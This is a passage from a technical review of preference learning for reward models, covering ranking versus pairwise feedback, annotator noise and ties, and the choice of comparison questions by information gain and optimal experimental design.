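Haldar and colleagues tested f-RPO on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, five chatbots of different abilities wrote a response and a reward model ranked the responses. Two versions of f-RPO consistently beat the Plackett-Luce form of DPO at recovering the ranking and in the quality of the text. But the experiment included only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores. This excluded near-ties, where much of the order is noise and the choice of noise model matters most.

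### A test with rankings by a vision-language model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, published in August 2026, compares whole-list training, split pairs and ordinary pairwise comparisons in a robotics task. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. A reward model was trained on these rankings and then used to train the arm. In each training round, the vision-language model answered four questions, each about three, four or five randomly chosen images. The pairwise baseline also used four questions per round, each about two images.

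The table gives the share of attempts in which the trained arm succeeded, averaged over five training runs:

| Training data and loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three, whole-list loss | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of three, split loss | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Lists of four, whole-list loss | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of four, split loss | 84% | 52% | 45% |
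| Lists of five, whole-list loss | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of five, split loss | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The split loss did better in six of the nine matched comparisons and the whole-list loss in three. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* emphasises the largest difference, 26% against 7% for the button with lists of five. The p-value for that difference was 0.045 before correction for the nine comparisons and 0.405 after, so it could easily be due to chance. The theory predicts that splitting loses only 4% to 8% of the information at these list lengths. Five runs are too few to detect an effect that small when the standard errors of the success rates range from 3 to 22 percentage points.

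Surprisingly, lists of five did no better than pairs on average, even though a ranking of five near-equal images should be worth 5.4 pairwise comparisons. Lists of four had the highest average success rate under both losses, at 58% and 60%, but pairs reached 55%. One possible reason, raised in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, is that the model ranks less reliably when it has more images, since longer lists may include images that look too alike to rank. Another possible reason is that the arm's success depended more on exploration and luck than on how precisely the reward model had learned the preferences.

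A smaller experiment on the drawer task reduced the number of three-item lists per round from four to one. Average success fell from 74% to 49% with the whole-list loss and from 83% to 55% with the split loss. Individual runs ranged from complete failure to 85% success with the whole-list loss and to 100% with the split loss. Using one list per round took 182 questions, a quarter of the pairwise baseline's 728, but a ranking of three similar images is worth only 2.3 comparisons, so one list could not be expected to replace four comparisons.

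## How people answer when options are close

A ranking of four similar responses gives as much information as 3.83 comparisons only if the annotator follows the Plackett-Luce model. Annotators contradict themselves when options are close, as the model predicts. But they may also judge the lower places in a ranking less reliably than the top, and they react to similarities between options, which the model doesn't account for.

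### Contradictory answers to near-ties

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how often a person should repeat an answer. If someone picks A over B with probability p each time, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 50.5% for a utility gap of 0.2, 61% for a gap of 1 and 96% for a gap of 4.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) allows a rough check. Its 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions, where only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 17 of 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (74%) where they had called it much better. An answer of "about the same" the second time counted as a change. Under the model, these rates correspond to gaps of about 0.9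 and 1.7, but the samples are so small that the difference between the rates could be chance.

The researchers then trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 pairs, out of 821, with a "much better" answer. This made the answers more repeatable but removed the near-ties, where answers are most sensitive to the size of the gap between options.

Changing the form of the question produces more contradictions. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowdworkers compare 500 pairs of responses, with "equal" allowed, while other workers rated the same responses from 1 to 7. The ratings and comparisons disagreed for 59% of the pairs. Only 14% were outright reversals, and in the rest one method gave a tie and the other a winner. If the two methods had been unrelated but had produced each verdict as often as they did, they would have disagreed about 67% of the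 time.

Closeness explains some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. The two responses' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both methods produced the same winner, and by 1.28 when they produced opposite winners. But the workers also applied different standards. In one example, those comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while those rating it marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions. Collecting more answers would average out random noise, but it wouldn't remove a difference in standards.

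Annotators also agree more often when preferences are stronger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people judged each pair and said how strong their preference was. The paper compares each annotator's choice with the choices of the others who judged the same pair. Agreement was 96.35% when the others reported weak preferences on average and 100% when they reported stronger ones. All of the roughly 118 disagreements among 7,165 votes occurred in the weak-preference cases. The rates are this high partly because the analysis includes only cases where all the other annotators preferred the same option.

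Some of the noise in people's answers comes from how the task is set up. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that the share of comparisons without disagreement among annotators rose from 63% to 75% after its developers refined their instructions in pilot rounds.

### Noisier lower ranks

Economists have long suspected that people rank their favourites more reliably than the rest. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) describes the usual test. A researcher fits the Plackett-Luce model to first choices only, then to first and second choices, and so on down the ranking. If the model holds, every fit approaches the same utilities and the extra ranks only add precision.

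Chapman and Staelin reported in 1982 that the estimates changed as lower ranks were included. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that they often shrank steadily with each added rank, as if people became less certain further down the list. According to Yan and Yoo, several later studies also found unstable estimates, although Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1992) and Layton (2000) found that some estimates grew.

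We can describe this decline by multiplying all the utilities by a sensitivity at each choice. As with attention, the Fisher information then falls with the square of the sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.6 over the three choices in a ranking of four, the ranking loses nearly a third of its value:

| Choice | Value at full sensitivity | Sensitivity | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
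| Best of four | 1.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Best of the remaining three | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Better of the last two | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Full ranking | 3.83 | | 2.71 |

The ranking still gives more information than splitting the four responses into two separate pairs, which yields 2 comparisons. It would give less only if each choice were less than about 55% as sensitive as the one before. But the last choice now adds little, so a developer might reasonably stop after the top two.

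A learner that ignores the decline also gets the utilities wrong. In this example, the whole-list loss would shrink every small gap by 17%, no matter how many rankings the learner had. Some econometric models avoid this by estimating a separate sensitivity for each place in the ranking.

Yan and Yoo show that estimates can also shrink because the noise in people's impressions doesn't follow the Gumbel distribution, even when people form one impression of each option and rank by it without any loss of care. In one example, the best of three options has a utility 2.22 above the worst and the noise is uniform, meaning that every value within a fixed range is equally likely. With unlimited data, the estimate of this gap is 2.21 from first choices alone and 1.85 from full rankings. With normally distributed noise, the estimate falls from 2.33 to 1.97.

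Both drops are about as large as the 17% in the example of declining care, so the standard test can't show whether people are careless about the lower ranks or the model's noise formula is wrong. A developer would need to know which, because better working conditions might improve careless rankings but wouldn't correct the formula.

### Options with similar content

Luce's axiom fails most clearly when some options are near copies of others. In the standard example, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each of the three options a third of the time. But the commuter would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

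A learner trained only on these choices would give the car twice the weight of either bus, a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, although the commuter values all three equally. The same could happen if an annotator picked a favourite from four equally good responses, three of them paraphrases of one another. The annotator might pick the fourth response half the time and each paraphrase a sixth of the time, for an apparent gap of 1.1.

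Full rankings change the error, and its size depends on the loss. Suppose the commuter ranks the car either above both buses or below both, each half the time, and orders the buses at random. The estimates then approach these values:

| Data and loss | Estimated utility of the car minus that of a bus |
|---|---|
| Favourite only | +0.69 |
| Full ranking, whole-list loss | −0.25 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | 0 |

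Whenever one bus comes first, the other comes second, and the whole-list loss counts that second place as another, independent defeat for the car. The split loss gets the right answer because the car beats each bus half the time. Developers who suspect that their responses overlap therefore have another reason to split rankings into pairs.

Similarity can also distort single comparisons. If two responses share most of their text, an annotator who happens to like the shared part will think better of both, and that part of the noise cancels in the comparison. If the noise in the two responses has a correlation of 0.75, the noise in their difference is half as large as it would be for unrelated responses. A gap of 0.2 then produces a win rate of 60% instead of 55%, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model would give a gap of 0.4. In an extreme case, two essays might be identical except for one wrong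 date. The error barely lowers the essay's value, but nearly everyone who notices it will prefer the correct version.

Comparing slightly different versions of a response may therefore be more useful than the earlier calculation suggested. That calculation assumed that the noise stayed the same, so reducing the feature difference to a twentieth meant that the learner needed 400 times as many answers. If the noise also fell to a twentieth, the learner would need no more answers than before, but win rates alone can't show whether the noise has fallen.

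Economists have built models that allow the noise to be correlated across options. *A Discrete Choice Model for Ordered Alternatives* (Small, 1987) allows this for options that are close together in a natural order, and provides a test of the standard model against this alternative. *A framework for analyzing rank ordered panel data* extends the idea to rankings and applies it to a survey of Shanghai households about conventional and alternative-fuel cars.

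### Ties and degrees of preference

Letting annotators answer "about the same" provides evidence of how much they prefer one option to the other. Developers often discard this evidence because the usual Bradley-Terry loss requires each comparison to have a winner.

In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold t:

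P(A wins) = σ(gap − t)

P(B wins) = σ(−gap − t)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When t is 0.69, equal options tie a third of the time, options 2 apart tie 15% of the time, and options 4 apart tie 3% of the time. A single tie is therefore good evidence against a large gap. Bıyık and colleagues use a similar threshold to model an "About Equal" answer in robot learning.

Under this model, a tie option also makes the remaining choices more reliable, because people choose it when their impressions are nearly equal. The Fisher information about the gap between two equal options rises by 19%, from 0.25 to 0.296. But a learner that discards the ties and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model will overestimate small gaps by a third, estimating a gap of 0.2 as 0.27.

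Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two options' weights. The odds between a win for A and a win for B then stay at exp(gap), regardless of how often ties occur. Discarding ties causes no bias in this model, but if equal options tie a third of the time, offering a tie option lowers the Fisher information by a third instead of raising it. A developer could find out which model fits better by giving only some annotators a tie option and checking whether their remaining choices are more one-sided than the other annotators' choices.

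People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected experts' judgments of aesthetic quality, and the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking. Assuming that everyone has the same threshold for declaring a tie would therefore misrepresent many annotators.

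Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removed the tie option to discourage annotators from staying neutral. Annotators instead said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gives six possible grades, three in favor of each response. They could also reject both responses as invalid.

If each grade reflects the difference the annotator perceives at that moment, grades add proportionally less to a bare choice when the options are close than when the winner is predictable. For two equal options, six equally common grades raise the Fisher information from 0.25 to 0.324, and even an exact report of the perceived difference would raise it only to 0.333. At a gap of 4, the same six grades provide about four times as much information as a bare choice.

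Annotators found it hard to agree on grades. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the raw grades scored 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these differed widely, which raised the score to 0.843. Removing outliers would increase agreement in any dataset, so the higher score doesn't show that the remaining grades are accurate.

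They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, for example because two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. Such a split is direct evidence that the gap between the responses is small. Without these pairs, the reward model has less training data to keep it from giving similar responses very different scores.

The dataset shows that comparisons can pick up differences that ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. But some slight preferences may not reflect quality. Annotators called the second response slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, which are the odds that a gap of 0.2 would produce. They might tend to favour whatever they read last, but the second response also had higher helpfulness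 ratings on average, so it may have been better more often.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether grading the strength of preferences improves reward models, using RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5. Multiplying the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, raised the score to 92.7. Requiring a larger margin between scores for stronger preferences left it at 91.5. When training started from a model already trained on ratings, the three methods produced scores of 92.7, 93.7 and 93.0, in the same order.

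### Response time and agreement

Developers can also look for signs of preference strength that annotators don't report, such as response time. People often answer faster when their preference is strong, but speed also varies by person and task. *ResponseRank* therefore compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to the faster ones. It uses the Plackett-Luce loss, applied to a ranking of comparisons instead of responses.

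In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses and four people judged each pair. They trained each version 30 times and scored it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

| Sign of strength | Result compared with the Bradley-Terry model |
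|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

Response time may have failed as a measure of preference strength because the annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which added to the recorded time. When the method used agreement between annotators instead, it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley-Terry model. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, so a developer who normally pays for one judgment per pair would need fewer pairs without needing fewer judgments.

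### The time annotators need

A ranking of four near-equal responses is as informative as 3.83 pairwise comparisons, so it is a better use of annotators' time than comparing two separate pairs unless it takes more than 1.9 times as long. If sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.6 down the list, that limit drops to 1.4 times.

Reading probably takes up most of the time when responses are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult question. Choosing and also marking the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% more. Asking for more detail may therefore add little time once people have read the responses carefully.

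When items are short, the time an answer takes depends more on the judgment itself. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) compares two ways of ordering 50 medical images by the severity of their flaws. Comparing every pair took 1,225 judgments and 25.1 minutes. A sorting procedure that used earlier answers to choose each pair took about 210 judgments and 10.6 minutes. This cut the number of judgments by 83% but the time by only 58%, because each judgment took 2.6 times as long. The reason may be that sorting asks about similar images more often.

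Comparisons aren't always quicker than ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption described an image, and they were not significantly faster at comparing captions. But they found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) finds that whether ranking or rating works better depends on how different the items are. When annotators judged the coherence of summaries, ranking gave reliable results in less time than rating. When they judged repetition, ranking was at first less reliable, and annotators said the summaries were hard to rank because most avoided repetition well. With additional annotation, ranking became as reliable as rating.

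A developer can also ask for only the easiest parts of a ranking. In best-worst scaling, annotators name the best and worst of several items and leave the rest unordered. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) notes that with four items this settles five of the six pairs. If an annotator picks the best of four near-equal items, then picks the worst of the remaining three by the same formula with the signs reversed, the answer is worth 2.83 comparisons. This is as much as ranking the top two, and the annotator doesn't have to choose between the two middle items.

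None of these studies timed people ranking several chatbot responses, the task that matters most to chatbot developers, so the time limits above remain untested for it.

### Near-certain preferences

Asking only questions with obvious answers would avoid most of these inconsistencies, but it would make the estimated gaps between good options very sensitive to small changes in win rates. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example that amounts to two responses that each beat a third about 98% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that each would beat the other half the time. If the first response's win rate against the third were 99.99% instead, the model would predict that it beats the second 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) In 100 comparisons with the third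 response, the first would lose about two at the lower win rate and probably none at the higher one.

They also trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second 99% of the time in the training data, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. Small changes in the data could move the chatbot's preference for one animal over another from near 0% to near 100%, even for the first and third, which it had never seen compared. Some of the large shifts occurred where the theory did not predict them, and the researchers suggest this may be due to the chatbot's existing biases and difficulties in training.

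Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry in this respect, and suggest that longer rankings may make training more robust. But their proof is about how the probability of one complete ranking changes with that of another. Plackett-Luce gives the same probabilities for pairs as Bradley-Terry, so the jump from 50% to 99.5% would be just as large. Comparing the two good responses directly, in a pair or in a ranking, would give the learner much better evidence about the gap between them.

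## Choosing questions by expected information gain

Some comparisons reveal far more than others, so a developer with a limited budget has reason to choose questions carefully. In active learning, the learner chooses the questions itself, based on the answers it already has.

The learner starts with a probability distribution over the possible utilities, or over the feature weights that determine them. It scores every candidate question, asks the one with the highest score and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The update multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the actual answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The learner then repeats the process with the updated distribution. Finding the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so most methods are greedy and choose each question as if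 it were the last. They differ mainly in how they score questions.

### Why unpredictable answers are not enough

Uncertainty sampling chooses the question whose answer the learner is least able to predict. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes it as a common way to select response pairs for reward models. But an answer can be unpredictable merely because it is noisy, in which case asking the question wastes the annotator's time.

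Suppose the learner has two equally likely hypotheses: annotators value only clarity, or they value only detail. It can ask about three pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical. In the second, one response is 0.4 points clearer and the other is 0.4 points more detailed. In the third, both differences are 2.9 points. Each point is worth one unit of utility to annotators who value that feature.

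| Pair | Clearer response wins if people value clarity | Clearer response wins if people value detail | Predictive entropy | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Slightly different | 60% | 40% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Very different | 95% | 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

If the two responses are very different and the clearer one wins, the learner's confidence that people value clarity rises from 50% to 95%. If they are only slightly different, the same answer raises it to just 60%, and if they are identical, it stays at 50%.

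Uncertainty sampling gives all three questions the same score at first. After one answer about the very different pair, the learner can predict the next answer with 90% confidence for that pair, 59% for the slightly different pair and still only 50% for the identical pair. A learner using uncertainty sampling will therefore keep asking about the identical pair for ever and learn nothing from the answers. A learner that maximises expected information gain would repeat the question about the very different pair, which now has an expected gain of 0.17 bits.

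In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the information expected from an experiment, and in 1992 David MacKay applied the idea to choosing training data. The direct calculation compares the entropy of the learner's beliefs before and after each possible answer. With 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the learner would have to update its beliefs 20,000 times before asking a question.

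In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) avoided this by calculating the same quantity from the entropy of the answer, as in the table. The learner can then score every candidate question using only its current beliefs. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it favours questions on which the hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions. To apply it to preferences, they treated each comparison as a classification problem in which the learner predicts whether the first or second option wins.

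Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD against random selection and seven other rules on three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets and three preference tasks. BALD was the best or among the best on all of them. Choosing the question whose answer was least predictable worked badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points, but it matched BALD on many of the real datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Comparisons of near-equal responses, however, are very noisy.

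### From volume removal to information gain

Many researchers in robotics used a different rule, volume removal, which has the same weakness. It also multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the answer, but it omits the rescaling. The total then falls below 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. The learner asks the question with the largest expected loss:

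expected volume removed = 1 − (P(1)² + … + P(K)²)

Here P(1) to P(K) are the learner's predicted probabilities that the person will pick each of the K options.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that K identical options achieve the highest possible score. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal 1/K, and no question can score more than 1 − 1/K. Identical options reach this limit because each has a probability of 1/K under every hypothesis. For a pair, either answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, so it removes half the volume without changing which hypotheses are more likely.

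With two options the formula becomes 2P(1 − P), which ranks questions in the same order as predictive entropy. All three pairs in the table score 0.5. Volume removal had still worked well in practice, and Bıyık and colleagues suggest this was because the search for the best question usually stopped at a local optimum, which could be more informative than the global optimum.

They replaced it with information gain. Their method draws M sets of weights from the learner's current beliefs and calculates

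gain ≈ (1/M) × sum over weights and options of P(option given weights) × log₂(P(option given weights) / average P(option))

For the very different pair, each hypothesis contributes 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5), which is 0.71 bits. The calculation takes about as much computing as volume removal.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. For each task they generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories as candidate questions and simulated 100 users with different reward weights. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four tasks. With information gain, the simulated users also made far fewer wrong choices than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

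Adding an "About Equal" answer sped up learning with both information gain and volume removal, and information gain still performed better. The extra answer helps volume removal because identical options no longer get the highest score, but at the tie threshold used in the simulations, an identical pair still scores 0.64, close to the limit of 0.67 for a question with three possible answers. The researchers repeated the simulations without the "About Equal" responses to test whether the ties themselves were informative. Learning slowed in three of the four tasks and hardly changed in the abstract one. The tie option also helped when the learner had to estimate each user's threshold.

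They then ran user studies with 15 people for the simulated car and tossing robot and 12 people for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen which question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options in those questions apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. For those two tasks, participants also compared the behaviours learned under each rule and preferred the one learned with information gain.

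These studies did not include random questions, so they show that information gain improves on a flawed rule but not how much it improves on choosing questions at random. The method also depends on an accurate model of people's errors. If annotators in the earlier example answered a fifth of questions at random, the question about the very different pair would yield 0.42 bits instead of 0.71. A learner whose model left out these random answers would be 95% confident after one answer when it should be 86% confident.

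### When to stop asking

A greedy learner might miss a better sequence of questions, but Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee on how much information it gains. If it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best sequence contains, it gains at least 1 − ε times as much information as that sequence. With the same number of questions, it gains at least 63% as much, and with three times as many, at least 95%.

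They also propose that the learner stop asking when no question's expected information gain exceeds its cost, which the developer sets in bits. In the example with clarity and detail, at a cost of 0.2 bits per question, the learner would ask about the very different pair once, for 0.71 bits, and then stop, because asking again would yield only 0.17. In the simulations, the learner stopped close to the point where the total information gained minus the total cost was highest.

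The proofs of both results assume that earlier answers never make later questions more informative. This holds on average if the learner fixes its questions in advance, but an active learner uses each answer to choose the next question. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the greedy guarantee fails in this case.

Suppose a person drinks either only tea or only coffee, with equal probability. Tea drinkers firmly prefer either green or black tea, coffee drinkers firmly prefer either strong or mild coffee, and both answer at random about the drink they avoid. Asking "tea or coffee?" yields 1 bit. Asking either "green or black?" or "strong or mild?" first yields only half a bit, because half of all people answer at random. Once the person's drink is known, the relevant follow-up yields a full bit.

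If the first question costs 1.05 bits and each follow-up costs 0.55, the stopping rule ends the session immediately because every possible first question costs more than it yields. Yet asking two questions would yield 2 bits at a cost of 1.6. The stopping rule is therefore not always optimal either, but Myers and colleagues still select questions greedily because the method tends to work well in practice.

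### Choosing which options to rank

Myers and colleagues use information gain to choose lists for people to rank. The rankings come from several people and aren't labeled by who gave them. From these rankings, the learner estimates each person's reward function and how often each person answers.

Pairwise comparisons may not reveal that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. Suppose half the annotators always rank three responses A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if all annotators were indifferent. Full rankings reveal the two groups, because indifferent annotators would produce all six orders. Myers and colleagues show that, under the Plackett-Luce model, rankings of six options are generally enough to separate two reward functions, and rankings of eight to separate six.

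Six options have 720 possible orders, so calculating the probability of every order for every candidate list would take too long. The learner instead draws 100 hypotheses from its current beliefs and simulates one ranking of the list from each. It scores the list by how much more probable each ranking is under the hypothesis that produced it than on average across hypotheses. It then swaps options in and out of the list, one at a time, to look for a higher score.

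The researchers tested this on a simulated lunar lander and on a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves. The table shows how much less data information gain needed to match the accuracy of random lists in predicting new rankings:

| Task | Simulated annotators | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | About 35% less | About 35% less |
| Robot and shelves | About 25% less | About 10% less |

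In the lander study, 24 people each received one of two hidden instructions before every ranking, either to land softly or to stay in the air. The shelf study put 26 people in pairs and mixed each pair's rankings together. Each method chose 15 lists per person or pair. The researchers suggest that selection helped less with the shelves because that task was easier to learn. Volume removal did worse than random selection in the lander simulations.

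These savings are useful but small compared with the benefit of asking for rankings. A full ranking of six near-equal options is worth 7.1 random comparisons, whereas a 35% saving makes each ranking worth about 1.5 random rankings.

### Questions that improve the final choice

Information gain counts every bit of information about the utilities equally, whether or not it affects what the developer does. That makes sense for a reward model that will have many uses, but if the developer only wants to find one good response, some of the most informative questions are useless.

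Suppose A and B are the two best responses, and their utilities differ by 0.4, with each equally likely to be the better one. Two much worse responses, C and D, differ by 2.9, and again either is equally likely to be better. Comparing C with D yields 0.71 bits about responses the developer won't use. Comparing A with B yields only 0.03 bits, but choosing the winner instead of guessing raises the expected utility of the final choice by 0.04.

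The expected value of information directly measures how much an answer should improve the learner's choice. It is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. Calculating it is slow, because the learner has to find the best choice again for every possible answer to every candidate question.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for choosing questions that ask for a person's favourite among K options. If the developer were instead letting the person choose freely from K options, the best set to offer would be the one in which the person's favourite has the highest expected utility. Under very general assumptions, that set is also the best question to ask.

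In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) outline the proof for people who always pick their true favourite. Asking about a set is worth at least as much as offering it, because the learner can recommend whatever the person picks. Any question can also be turned into a set to offer by replacing each option with what the learner would recommend if the person picked it. Offering this new set is worth at least as much as asking the original question, so no question can be worth more than the best set to offer.

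Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, apply the same rule to searches over continuous designs and bound the loss when answers are noisy. For pairs, the question the rule selects is worth at most 0.28 less on the log-odds scale than the best question would be if answers were error-free. For sets of four, the difference is at most 0.60. The bound is useful when the options differ by several units, but it guarantees nothing when they all lie within 0.2 of one another, because even choosing the worst option then loses less than 0.28.

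They tested qEUBO on six problems with simulated answers, including the design of a car cabin, preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and an animation of fire. After some initial random questions, each method chose 150 more. When each question compared two options, qEUBO found better options than its competitors on every problem except the car cabin. One competitor, multinomial predictive entropy search, maximises information about which option is best and ignores the other utilities. It did significantly worse than qEUBO and took up to three times as long to choose each question.

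All the leading methods needed fewer questions with sets of four than with pairs, but going from four to six helped less. This is consistent with the value of a best-of-K choice growing more slowly as K increases.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model to identify the better response in every pair of a dataset, a goal that again favors near-ties. If the gap in reward between two responses is known to lie between 1 and 5, the winner is already clear, and narrowing the range wastes labels. If the gap lies between −0.3 and 0.5, the range is narrower but the winner is still unknown. Their method therefore concentrates on the pair with the highest ratio of uncertainty to gap size. On real and synthetic preference data, it needed fewer labels than existing methods.

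Under this goal, a mistake about a near-tie counts as much as any other. Near-ties take by far the most labels to settle, so they can use up most of those available. A developer who trains a chatbot on the scores may prefer to use some of those labels to measure the larger gaps.

### Neural networks and language models

Information gain is harder to calculate for large neural networks, because the calculation requires comparing a range of plausible reward models to find where their predictions conflict. A common solution is to train several networks separately, which multiplies the computation required.

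In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a single network and track uncertainty only along the directions in which its parameters changed most during a short initial training run. Within this much smaller space, they represent the uncertainty as a normal distribution and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. They can then draw as many plausible networks as they need for the formula of Bıyık and colleagues. On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other ways of representing uncertainty in data efficiency and ran much faster.

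*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies information gain to labels for individual qualities of language model responses. To make its predictions easier to interpret, its reward model first estimates qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then uses them to predict which response people prefer. Labelling every quality of every response would be too expensive, so the learner chooses the labels with the highest expected information gain. It learned the qualities from fewer labels than the baseline methods did, and predicted preferences about as accurately.

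Active selection does not always help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, which collects preferences on the chatbot's own latest responses, using AI judges instead of human annotators. The judges did not consistently prefer the trained chatbot to its starting version more often when pairs were chosen actively than when they were chosen at random, and active selection made each round take about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's responses were already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

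The tested rule first selects the prompts for which the chatbot's responses are most unpredictable, which is different from uncertainty about what a judge will prefer. Among those, it selects the pairs with the largest gap in the scores implied by the chatbot's own probabilities. If the learner takes a gap of 4 at face value, the answer is so predictable that it can yield at most 0.13 bits. Because the rule does not select for information gain, the result is evidence against this particular rule more than against choosing questions by information gain.

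Active selection made training more stable for the weakest chatbot, Gemma-2B. When the goal was harmlessness, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, because some training runs failed badly. With active selection, the average stayed within half a point of its starting level. The differences were much smaller for the stronger chatbots.

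## Choosing questions by optimal experimental design

Annotators usually work in parallel, and retraining a reward model after every answer would be slow, so developers send out questions in batches. If each batch is filled with the questions that score highest individually, many of them may be nearly the same. Optimal experimental design avoids this by scoring the whole batch together.

### Scoring a set of questions

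D-optimal design adds up the Fisher information matrices of the individual comparisons and picks the set of questions whose total has the largest determinant. For two features, the total is a matrix [a, b; b, c] with determinant ac − b².

The determinant measures how precisely the answers determine all the weights together. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) describes an ellipsoid around the estimated weights that probably contains the true weights, and whose volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. If the questions don't test some combination of weights, the determinant is zero and the ellipsoid is infinitely long in the direction of that combination.

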